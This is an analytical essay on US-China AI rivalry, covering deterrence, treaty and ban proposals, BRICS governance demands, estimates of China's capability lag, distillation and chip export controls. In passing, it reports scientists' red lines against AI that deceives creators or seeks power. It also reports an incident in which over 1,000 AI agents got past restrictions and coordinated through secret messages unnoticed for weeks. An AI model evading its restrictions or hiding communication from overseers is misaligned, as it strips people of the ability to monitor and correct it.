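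Replying to critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its AI lead into permanent dominance. They say the threat of sabotage would exist anyway, so governments should try to stabilise it. MIRI agrees that states will not sit idle. MAIM is therefore quite plausible as a forecast of how a frightened government might behave, but to work as a policy it needs red lines that both sides can see and rules for escalation, and neither side has accepted such rules. It also needs Beijing to believe that an American superintelligence is coming and would endanger China. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists China's expectations first among the parts of the argument.

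### Talking a race into being

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, was warning about the language of racing well before the current AI boom. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. Both the race and the rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. His later work *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) disputes the claim that the United States and China are both sprinting for superintelligence, and warns that acting on the claim could make it true.

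American companies and officials say that China is racing, and cite this as a reason to build faster and regulate less. Chinese officials then read American plans for "global dominance" and see a reason to speed up, which seems to prove the Americans right. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei's call for "robust military superiority" gives Beijing grounds for worry. Warnings about safety can feed the same cycle. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes Anthropic's warnings seriously but objects to using them as a pretext for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

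Much of the rivalry, including export controls, military purchases of AI and huge data centres, would continue even if nobody called it a race. The criticism applies best to the narrower claim that the two countries are racing to *superintelligence*, because there has been little evidence that China is doing so. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take human-level AI seriously, but not yet AI far beyond it. That may be changing, since Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". American talk of a race may have encouraged this shift, as Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument would predict. Better models alone might also have caused it, and nothing published so far separates the two causes.

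### What Chinese and Western scientists have agreed

Scientists from both countries have met four times at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and issued a joint statement each time (IDAIS, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*).

- **Near Oxford, October 2023:** The scientists called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance.
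- **Beijing, March 2024:** They proposed "red lines" against AI systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.
- **Venice, September 2024:** They declared AI safety a "global public good" and called for emergency agreements between states and research into verification. They also wanted developers to prove to their own governments that their systems would not cross the red lines, as Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets out.
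- **Shanghai, July 2025:** They said that some existing systems had already shown a tendency to undermine their creators' controls, and asked for an international body to coordinate standards for the red lines.

The signatories include respected researchers such as Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. Several signatories had close ties to government or the leading AI companies. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed at Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. So the idea that uncontrolled AI threatens both countries is not just a Western one. According to IDAIS, Chinese officials responded enthusiastically to the Beijing red lines.

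The statements are not binding, however, and none calls for the general halt that MIRI wants. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the red lines in 2024, and his company now wants a model that trains itself. Such a model might cross the red line on self-improvement, depending on how much human approval the process still requires, and no outside body has the power to decide whether it does.

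### The Sanders-Casar bill

American politicians took up the idea of a ban in September 2026, after a series of accidents. In July, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had got past their restrictions and coordinated through tens of thousands of secret messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Violators could face 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through agreements, work with allies and export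 controls.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human mental performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a much lower bar than the usual one. The libertarian magazine *Reason* argued in November 2026 that the ban would criminalise today's AI, a fair concern if the definition is read literally. MIRI's draft avoids part of the problem by using compute, which inspectors can count, as a stand-in for danger.

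Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said it was unclear how much support the bill would attract, but noted that Sanders and Bannon already both oppose data centres. By November, Casar was calling a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

### Would a pause reward the less scrupulous?

The usual objection to such plans is that only careful countries would stop. MIRI's researchers largely accept this objection to a pause by one country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. This is a serious problem for the Sanders-Casar bill, because neither its ban nor its pause depends on China doing the same.

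The treaty's supporters have a better reply, because they propose that both countries stop together. They add that if nobody can control superintelligence, a country that cheats and builds it first gains nothing. Checks would only have to make each side fairly confident that the other is complying. This argument should persuade a government that believes in the shared danger, but it does little to reassure one that thinks control is achievable and expects its rival to cheat, because that government still believes its rival could gain by cheating.

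The draft treaty also lets countries keep their chips, under supervision. If the agreement collapsed, the United States could probably restart faster than China because it has far more chips. That should reassure the United States, but it gives China a reason to hesitate. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them, so that any country that broke the treaty would need perhaps a decade to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI.

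## The case China and BRICS make for shared access and UN rules

MIRI's draft treaty and Amodei's coalition of democracies would each let a few governments decide how much AI everyone else could have. BRICS leaders object to this kind of exclusion. They argue that every country has a right to the technology, and that governments should write the rules at the United Nations, where every state has a voice.

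Recent events give China and the other BRICS members some grounds for complaint. A few American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and an American export-control decision cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 for users everywhere. Washington's November rule also tightened limits on chip sales to Brazil and Indonesia, neither of which is its military rival. The BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026), a meeting of the members' national academies, complained that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms". The complaint is fair, although China is one of those countries.

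China made proposals in a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and an Action Plan in July 2025. That same month, it joined the other BRICS members in a statement on AI. BRICS works by consensus, so the statement is a better guide to what China and the other members can all support.

### What the leaders asked for in Rio

BRICS leaders adopted their *Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* at a summit in Rio de Janeiro on 6 and 7 July 2025. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), it was the first document on the subject that they had all agreed on.

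BRICS leaders want the UN at the centre of AI governance partly because they fear that a growing number of separate schemes could widen the gap between strong and weak countries and make global rules less legitimate. They wrote that duplication must be avoided "at all costs". They backed two UN projects, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel, and asked for developing countries to have a real part in both. Companies, researchers and regional bodies could contribute, but governments would keep the "fundamental and leading role".

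BRICS leaders declared that all countries have "the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI". For them, access doesn't depend on a country's politics, whereas Amodei and the White House would have countries earn it by joining a coalition or alliance. To put that right into practice, the leaders called for cooperation on access to "AI technology and critical components", fewer barriers to research funding, help from development banks, and training. They did not mention chips, export controls or the United States, but American controls are an obvious target because chips are the components that most countries lack and the leaders also wanted to avoid barriers to AI supply chains.

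Other demands concern training data. The leaders wanted developing countries to have fair and secure access to good data, subject to privacy law, intellectual property and national security. Those exceptions are wide enough for a government to refuse almost any request. The leaders also wanted developers to pay copyright holders fairly for using their work. Digital Watch's *BRICS calls for AI data regulations amid challenges with de-dollarisation* traces this demand to frustration with large technology companies that train models on vast amounts of unlicensed content.

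The leaders also encouraged open-source development, especially of small, specialised models that need fewer resources. This is probably their most practical idea for a country with little compute. A hospital that wants software to read X-rays may not need a frontier model, and it can adapt a small one for local languages and equipment. It would still depend on chipmakers, and on the model's original developer for better versions.

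### What safety means to BRICS

Most of the dangers in the Rio statement are ones governments already face, such as fraud, cyberattacks, fake videos, biased decisions and lost jobs. The leaders also worried that relying heavily on AI might make people worse at thinking for themselves. They asked for independent audits to catch bias and systems that make misuse easier to detect and prevent.

BRICS leaders said much less about AI that escapes human control. They wanted humans to keep "ultimate authority and oversight", and Xi has also called for AI to stay under human control. The principle is sound, but it gives developers no method for controlling a system that is better at its work than the people checking it. BRICS leaders set no specific limits like the red lines that scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024.

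The BRICS leaders' one passage on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most mental tasks, asks for ethical research and responsible deployment. The leaders mainly warned that if only "a few actors" had AGI, inequality could grow and other countries could become dependent on them. People who expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable would consider this concern irrelevant, since sharing such a system more widely would not make it safer. A treaty that stopped everyone from training larger models would also limit what BRICS leaders say is every country's right to develop AI.

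Wide access can conflict with safety even without superintelligence. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot cut off a user who plans a cyberattack, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The leaders answer that openness lets outsiders inspect and audit AI systems. Open models can also help defenders, as one helped Hugging Face. These are good arguments for sharing ordinary models, but they are much weaker for a model like Mythos, because publishing it would let attackers exploit the flaws it can find before defenders had repaired them.

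The guidelines also "strictly refer" to non-military uses of AI, so they place no limits on the drone swarms, cyber operations and intelligence work that drive much of the rivalry between Washington and Beijing.

### From Rio to New Delhi

BRICS ministers repeated these demands over the following year. Meeting at the UN in September 2025, foreign ministers asked for AI governance under the UN that takes account of national policies and sovereignty, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). In May 2026 they stressed cooperation to make AI resources easier to obtain, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026).

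The BRICS leaders' New Delhi Declaration of September 2026 treats AI largely as a means of development. Zhang (2026) reports in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* that the leaders see "immense opportunities" in AI for economic growth and sustainable development. According to the text in El Ciudadano, they also reaffirmed the UN's central role and complained that developing countries hold too few posts in its secretariat, including senior ones.

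The more distinctive part reflects India's influence as chair. IANS's *India shows way forward on multipolar digital economy at BRICS Summit* (2026) summarises an analysis by Tuhu Nugraha, who notes that the leaders placed AI alongside "digital public infrastructure". This infrastructure consists of shared systems for identity, payments and records on which governments and companies can build services, such as India's Aadhaar identity scheme and UPI payment network. The declaration welcomed work on a BRICS collection of such systems and on pilot projects.

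In the Rio statement, the leaders wanted every country to write its own AI rules but also wanted to avoid "regulatory fragmentation". India's approach offers a way to reconcile these aims. Nugraha's answer is interoperability, meaning common standards that let separate national systems work together. For example, two countries can link their payment networks without merging them or handing control to an international body. Governments that would not accept the same AI law might still agree on how to exchange data or recognise each other's digital credentials.

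Interoperability does not give countries more chips, however, and Nugraha expects most developing countries to keep depending on foreign cloud services, semiconductors and AI models. Interoperability is meant to let them combine suppliers and switch when they need to. A country might use American cloud services, Chinese hardware and Indian-inspired public systems together, which would give it more bargaining power than relying on one supplier, provided that Washington and Beijing both allow the combination.

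### Members with different interests

China is the only BRICS member that builds models near the frontier. If the rest of BRICS gained easier access to AI, Chinese companies could be among the main suppliers. India has reason to be cautious about relying on them, since China is its neighbour and strategic competitor as well as a major economic partner. India has also deepened its cooperation with the United States on technology and security. It therefore wants several suppliers, and an alternative to American technology that left it dependent on China would not meet that goal.

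China and India may also want different things from the UN. At the New Delhi summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said developing countries should become a "rule shaper" and called for equal participation in making international AI rules, according to The Pioneer's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (2026). He also renewed India's demand for reform of the UN Security Council, with a timetable. India wants more power in the UN, but China already has a permanent Security Council seat and a veto, so a UN-centred system suits Beijing without reform.

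India has not waited for the UN either. At the Rio meeting, Modi called for global standards for verifying digital content and invited the other leaders to an AI summit in India, according to PM India's *PM's statement during the BRICS session*. Participants in the resulting AI Impact Summit (2026) declared that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits. BRICS has the same aim, but the summit added another forum seven months after the BRICS leaders had warned against duplication, though they had also accepted that other frameworks could complement the UN.

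Brazil, the host in Rio, put more emphasis on concentrated private power. D'Auria, writing for the Brazilian chair's website, reports that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva warned against AI becoming a privilege of the few. Brazil has no developer comparable to OpenAI or DeepSeek, so it would gain from rules that made AI companies, including Chinese ones, pay for the material they use.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE have another way to get frontier AI, because Washington has reportedly offered it to Gulf states that drop Chinese technology. If that bargain holds, good relations with Washington are worth more to them than a general right of access that nobody enforces, and they could lose access to chips by campaigning against American export controls. For a poorer BRICS member such as Ethiopia, the promises of training, internet connections and development finance probably matter more than disputes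 over frontier chips.

These differences help explain why the common position is so general. *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that representatives of the BRICS parliaments endorsed "equitable access" in October 2026. They could all do so without deciding who should supply the technology or on what terms.

### Sovereignty and chip controls

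A sceptic can object that talk of sovereignty protects governments from their own citizens. BRICS leaders support each country's right to set its own AI rules and warn that fake content could stir up "social unrest" and weaken trust in public institutions. A democracy could use that language to justify action against forged election videos, but a government that censors its critics could also use it to treat criticism as a threat to public order. The leaders mentioned fundamental rights and privacy but gave no outside body the power to decide whether a government respects them.

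China already has binding AI rules, including model registration, labelling of AI output and security standards. Labels can help people spot fakes and registration can help officials find a dangerous model, but the same powers can help a state control what its citizens read. Under the Rio guidelines, Beijing would remain the judge of how it used these powers.

Defenders of the sovereignty principle argue that democracies support it too. Brazil, India and South Africa accepted the same wording, and the United States also insists on writing its own AI laws. Smaller countries have good reason to fear rules they had no part in making. These points answer the charge that the principle is only a cover for repression, but the principle gives people in repressive states no new protection.

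A second objection is that "equitable access" is a polite way to attack export controls. China would gain more than any other BRICS member if the controls ended, because it already has the engineers, power supply and AI companies to use more chips. An unrestricted right to components would remove the main way the United States holds China back.

The complaint can be valid even though it serves China's interests. Brazil and Indonesia also face licence requirements, and their hospitals and universities are harmed just as much whether or not Beijing objects. Washington could meet much of their complaint by approving sales to trusted buyers there while still refusing China. It would want some assurance about who used the chips, since Chinese developers already rent computing power abroad. But BRICS leaders claimed the right for "all countries", which leaves no room for treating China differently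 from other members. That wording helps China and may make it harder for the others to win their own concessions.

### Which demands would bind China

The Rio guidelines are not legally binding. Some of them would nevertheless cost China something if governments turned them into enforceable rules.

| Demand in the Rio statement | What it would require of China |
|---|---|
| Access to AI technology and "critical components" | Easier exports of its own components, possibly including rare-earth magnets |
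| Fair payment for copyrighted work used in AI | Payments by Chinese developers as well as American ones |
| Transparency about what goes into and comes out of models | More disclosure about training data, which developers can withhold even when they publish a model's parameters |
| Independent audits for bias | Checks on Chinese models by auditors whom neither the developer nor the state controls |
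| Open-source development "in line with national policies" | Nothing that Beijing has not already chosen |
| Each country's right to write its own AI rules | Nothing new |

The demand for access is the most awkward for Beijing, because China dominates the refining of critical minerals and its delayed licence rules for rare-earth magnets would restrict other countries' supplies. Any argument that Washington is unjust to deny countries the parts they need for AI should apply equally to Beijing. But the leaders never defined "critical components", so China could argue that the term covers Nvidia's chips but not its own minerals.

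The leaders also want international rules to come from "consensus-based processes", which would let either China or the United States block any rule it disliked. Consensus protects small countries from having rules forced on them, but it makes it very hard to impose any on the two countries that matter most.

China will chair BRICS in 2027 and host the next summit. According to The Pioneer, Modi wants members to finish a ten-point plan for reforming global governance before then, and has proposed a shared record of the responsible authority, deadline and progress for each BRICS decision. As chair, Beijing will be well placed to keep the discussion on access to other countries' chips, or to propose audits or payment for training data, which would put obligations on its own companies.

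## How far apart are the two countries, and do they want the same thing?

Amodei's plan to use part of America's lead for safety work succeeds only if the lead outlasts that work, and estimates of the lead in 2026 ranged from a few weeks to most of a year. Katzke and Futerman warn about a race to superintelligence, which applies only if both countries are trying to build it. China's government and its AI companies describe their aims quite differently.

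### Measuring the lead

Epoch AI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), both estimate the abilities of AI models and the difficulty of test tasks together, much as one might for students and exam questions. In CAISI's version, a model's chance of solving a task depends only on its ability minus the task's difficulty. The US lead is then the time since an American model first matched the ability of today's best Chinese model.

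CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, all weighted equally. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points on this scale means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times better. The closest American match for DeepSeek's model was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI applied the same method to a Zhipu model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

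*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) uses scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to estimate how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It matches each new open-weight model to the first closed model that had the same score. Epoch AI also compared open-weight and closed models in 2026, in general ability and in cyber security, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the cyber security result in *The Epoch Brief*. These comparisons are a fair guide to China's position because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

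| Estimate | Model that trails | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model at each point | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| yaroslavvb | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 2.2 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber security |
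| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3, cyber security only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The United States leads on the most recent scores. According to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 topped the Artificial Analysis index on 8 December with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, ranked twelfth with 47. In January the gap was four points, though on an older version of the index.

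### Why the estimates disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 Pro was about two months behind, because it matched recent American models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 90 per cent against 91 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent against 60. Developers can tune a model for a public test, and the questions may accidentally leak into its training data.

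CAISI is not neutral, since Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, as its parent agency, NIST, notes. But it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. Its estimate of eight months is therefore more credible than DeepSeek's estimate of two.

Most of the growth in the gap in autumn 2026 came from a change of test. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 on the old version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a version with harder tasks and mostly private questions or answers. The same model scored 46 on the new version, and its distance from the leader grew from 3 points to 12. New American models then widened the gap to 18 points.

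The new exam also favours long, independent work, such as running a scientific project, so a low score doesn't always mean that a model had memorised the answers to earlier tests. Chinese models also don't do badly on every private test. 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 28 per cent to 25.7 per cent, on a test of whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's code.

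A much smaller figure comes from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Stanford's AI Index put the gap there at 2.7 per cent in March 2026, The Next Web reports. In October the state newspaper's article *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the countries' top models at around 3 per cent. Arena's ratings, like chess ratings, have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means little. Voters may also prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one, and few test whether a model can break into a network.

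These estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it in April 2026. American companies may also hold back models because of their cyber abilities, in which case the estimates would understate the real gap. Chinese developers could be hiding models too, but they have less compute to train them.

### One pair of models, three months or nine

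Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index and first in a ranking of web-page design. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) summed up the reaction. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports an argument by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute that K3 had overturned the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind.

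Someone who thought K3 was about as good as Mythos would therefore say that China was three months behind. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, gets nearly the same figure, 2.9 months, by comparing American and Chinese trends on the Artificial Analysis index. But on Epoch AI's index, scaling01 estimates K3 at 155.5 and Mythos at 161, so K3 had not caught up with Mythos. Moonshot's models had been gaining 13.8 points a year, and the calculation then runs as follows:

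- Time between the two releases: 3.3 months.
- Time for Moonshot to gain the missing 5.5 points: 5.5 ÷ 13.8 × 12 = 4.8 months.
- Total: 8.1 months.

scaling01 fits a line through all of Moonshot's models and gets 8.6 months. A line through the best models from every Chinese developer gives 11. The same two models are therefore about three months apart by release date and about nine by ability.

Most published estimates instead measure how long before K3 an American model first reached the same level. On Epoch AI's index, the gap was four to five months. This backward-looking lag can be shorter than a forward-looking one if the leader has just made a large jump that the follower has yet to match, as Anthropic had with Mythos.

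Later results support the longer figures. Six months after Mythos appeared, the best open-weight model scored 160 on the cyber version of Epoch AI's index, still below Mythos's 165. scaling01 had projected from the July trend that Chinese models would pass American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but the gap has since widened.

K3 was furthest behind in hacking, the field that worries security officials most. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models used about 20 of them to run code of their choice, the most serious kind of break-in, while K3 did so with none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5.

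### Price and open weights

Buyers may choose a cheaper model over a better one, so price has often made China look closer to the US than ability alone would. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 4 cents per test task, compared with $1.78 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reported in August that low prices were winning customers around the world for Chinese developers.

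Much of that price advantage has since disappeared among the most capable models. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 and costs $1.01 per task, while Zhipu's newest model scores 42 and costs $5.08. A model with a low price per word can still be expensive to use if it needs far more words to finish a task.

Open-weight models attract customers with low prices and by letting them keep their data on their own machines. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models also serve China's industrial policy, because cheap models spread quickly through factories, logistics and robotics, generating data from real use. The strategy has commercial limits, though. Moonshot lets companies use K3 internally without further conditions, but larger businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight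 AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

### How much China copies

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers keep up partly through distillation, which means training on the answers of American models. Anthropic says four Chinese firms used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct about 45 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed 28.8 million of these to operators it linked to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. SCSP, a Washington think tank, reports these figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* but notes that nobody has independently verified them. In a spring 2026 memorandum, the White House made the same accusation, describing "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns".

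SCSP records only one denial, from Alibaba, and it concerns a separate allegation about the supply of chips. Scholars at Fudan University treat distillation as an American allegation used to justify tighter controls. The Huxiu commentary, however, openly calls Nvidia's chips and the distillation of leading closed models the "two legs" on which Chinese AI has depended. It says China is losing access to both as the chip embargo tightens and American companies put up barriers to distillation.

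Copying certainly helps, but nobody has shown how much. scaling01 notes that Chinese scores have risen faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, despite China's smaller supply of compute. Distillation could explain that, but so could the usual advantage of building on what others have already worked out. Anthropic's counts are weak evidence against the idea that copying determines which lab ranks higher, since they include only the requests it caught. Moonshot allegedly made about an eighth as many requests as Alibaba, yet its best model ranked higher in December. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* credits Moonshot with skilful work on data, algorithms and model design.

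The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 was good at building web pages but poor at breaking into computer systems. American companies block many requests for attack code, so there is less of it to copy. If this explanation is right, better defences against copying would slow Chinese developers most in the abilities that American models already refuse to display.

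### What China is trying to build

Beijing's plans give priority to the widespread use of AI. The AI+ programme's best-known targets are for adoption, which is due to reach 90 per cent by 2030. Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, in April 2025 that AI development should be oriented towards applications. Chinese factories also install industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web. Fudan University describes a growing belief in Washington that China may not build the most powerful model but could be the first to use AI on an industrial scale.

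Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives the best-known reason to think China's plan to spread AI through its economy could work. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that gain most from a general-purpose technology are those that spread it through their whole economy, whoever invents it. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook its rivals by putting machine tools into many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. However, Ding doubts that China is good at spreading technology. In earlier work he found that it was much worse at this than at inventing new technologies. His theory also assumes that a technology takes decades to transform an economy, and an AI that could do research by itself might do so sooner.

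China's AI companies have larger ambitions. Liang Wenfeng has said since he founded DeepSeek in 2023 that its goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final aim was superintelligence. Zhipu also hopes for a model that trains itself.

The state has shown some interest too. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or just general-purpose AI. The city of Beijing has backed an institute devoted to the subject since 2020. *Qiushi*'s warning in November 2026 shows that the Party's theorists take the dangers of advanced AI seriously. None of this amounts to a national project to build superintelligence, although the government could keep one secret at an early stage. "Race" therefore describes the leading companies in both countries better than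 the two governments.

### Following the money

Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Huxiu cites an estimate that by the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic will each control more than 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek and five times as much as the main AI team at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

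Chinese companies can't buy all the chips they want, so their small budgets don't rule out an attempt to build superintelligence. Liang's complaint about compute and Chinese developers' efforts to rent chips abroad suggest they would spend far more on large models if they could. Investors seem willing to fund this. Zhipu had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, yet its market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, according to CAISI.

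China also divides its compute among more companies. The United States has three leading developers, while China has dozens of strong ones (Gul 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). This helps AI spread, because competition lowers prices and produces models for many uses. It would be a handicap if one enormous training run could decide the contest, unless the state made the companies pool their chips.

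### What the size of the lead changes

For a country considering a pause, the forward-looking gap matters most, because it estimates how long a rival would need to reach the point where the leader stopped. A six-month American pause would put China ahead if the gap were three months, but would leave America narrowly ahead if it were 8.6 months. America might lose less of its lead than this if Chinese developers had fewer new American models to copy.

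A short American lead gives both governments reason to hurry, because Beijing can hope to win and Washington could lose its lead by delaying. It also gives defenders little time. Bogaart and colleagues report that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. When the best open-weight models are about half a year behind, a dangerous ability may be available to anyone about six months after it appears in a closed American model. Washington therefore has a reason to want safety rules that cover Chinese developers, even while it is ahead.

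A long lead would make it safer for the United States to slow down, and would give China more reason to ask for limits, or to steal or sabotage what it could not match. But the United States may also be more tempted to extend a long lead. Huxiu reports that Claude led 26 per cent of model-development tasks at Anthropic in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If AI speeds up AI development, a lead of a few months could grow without anyone spending more. An American president would then have to give up a growing advantage to pause, and Chinese leaders might decide they could not wait for a pause.

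If only American companies are seriously trying to build superintelligence, the argument that China will build it anyway is much weaker, and the United States is taking risks to beat a country that has a different goal. Washington might still be afraid to slow down. Chinese developers already have the engineers, though they would find it harder to get the chips, and they could switch to pursuing superintelligence before American intelligence could confirm it.

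If China mainly wants better factories and hospitals, it would give up little by accepting a ban on superintelligence alone. It would give up much more under MIRI's draft treaty, because the treaty's limits on training would also stop it from building larger models for ordinary use. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence soon also has little reason to bargain over it. That could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to believe that an American company was close to building it, since they would then have to choose between joining the race, trying to stop it by force and asking for an agreement.

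## Do chip export controls slow China down?

The United States tries to keep its lead over China mainly by restricting chip exports. These controls have left Chinese developers with much less compute than their American rivals. But Chinese companies have got around them on a large scale, and the controls have given Beijing another reason to replace Nvidia.

### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. Since October 2023, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China. A second limit, on performance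 per square millimetre of silicon, covers weaker chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers.

Washington and its allies also restrict the machines that make chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, has to print such circuits in several passes on older machines, which is slower and produces more defective chips.

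TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so rules that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss them. The US government therefore claims authority over foreign-made goods if the maker used American technology. It has put some Chinese chip designers on its Entity List, a list of organisations that suppliers need a licence to deal with. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that a chip factory in any country needs an American licence to deliver those designers' own chips to them. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended this authority over chipmaking machines, and the same package of rules restricted high-bandwidth memory.

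Officials can review a licence application case by case or with a "presumption of denial", which usually means refusal. They can open or close a market by switching between the two, without changing any technical limit.

### Four years of changing rules

The first controls, in October 2022, restricted exports that would advance China's "military modernization and surveillance efforts", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip needed a licence only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia legally sold China two chips with slower connections, the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1. The bureau dropped the test of connection speed in October 2023, so the A800 and H800 needed licences too.

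Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,400. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025, reversed that decision in July, and in August agreed to take 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. ABC News reports that he called the payment a tariff. The H200's TPP is more than six times that of the H20, which his administration had blocked eight months earlier.

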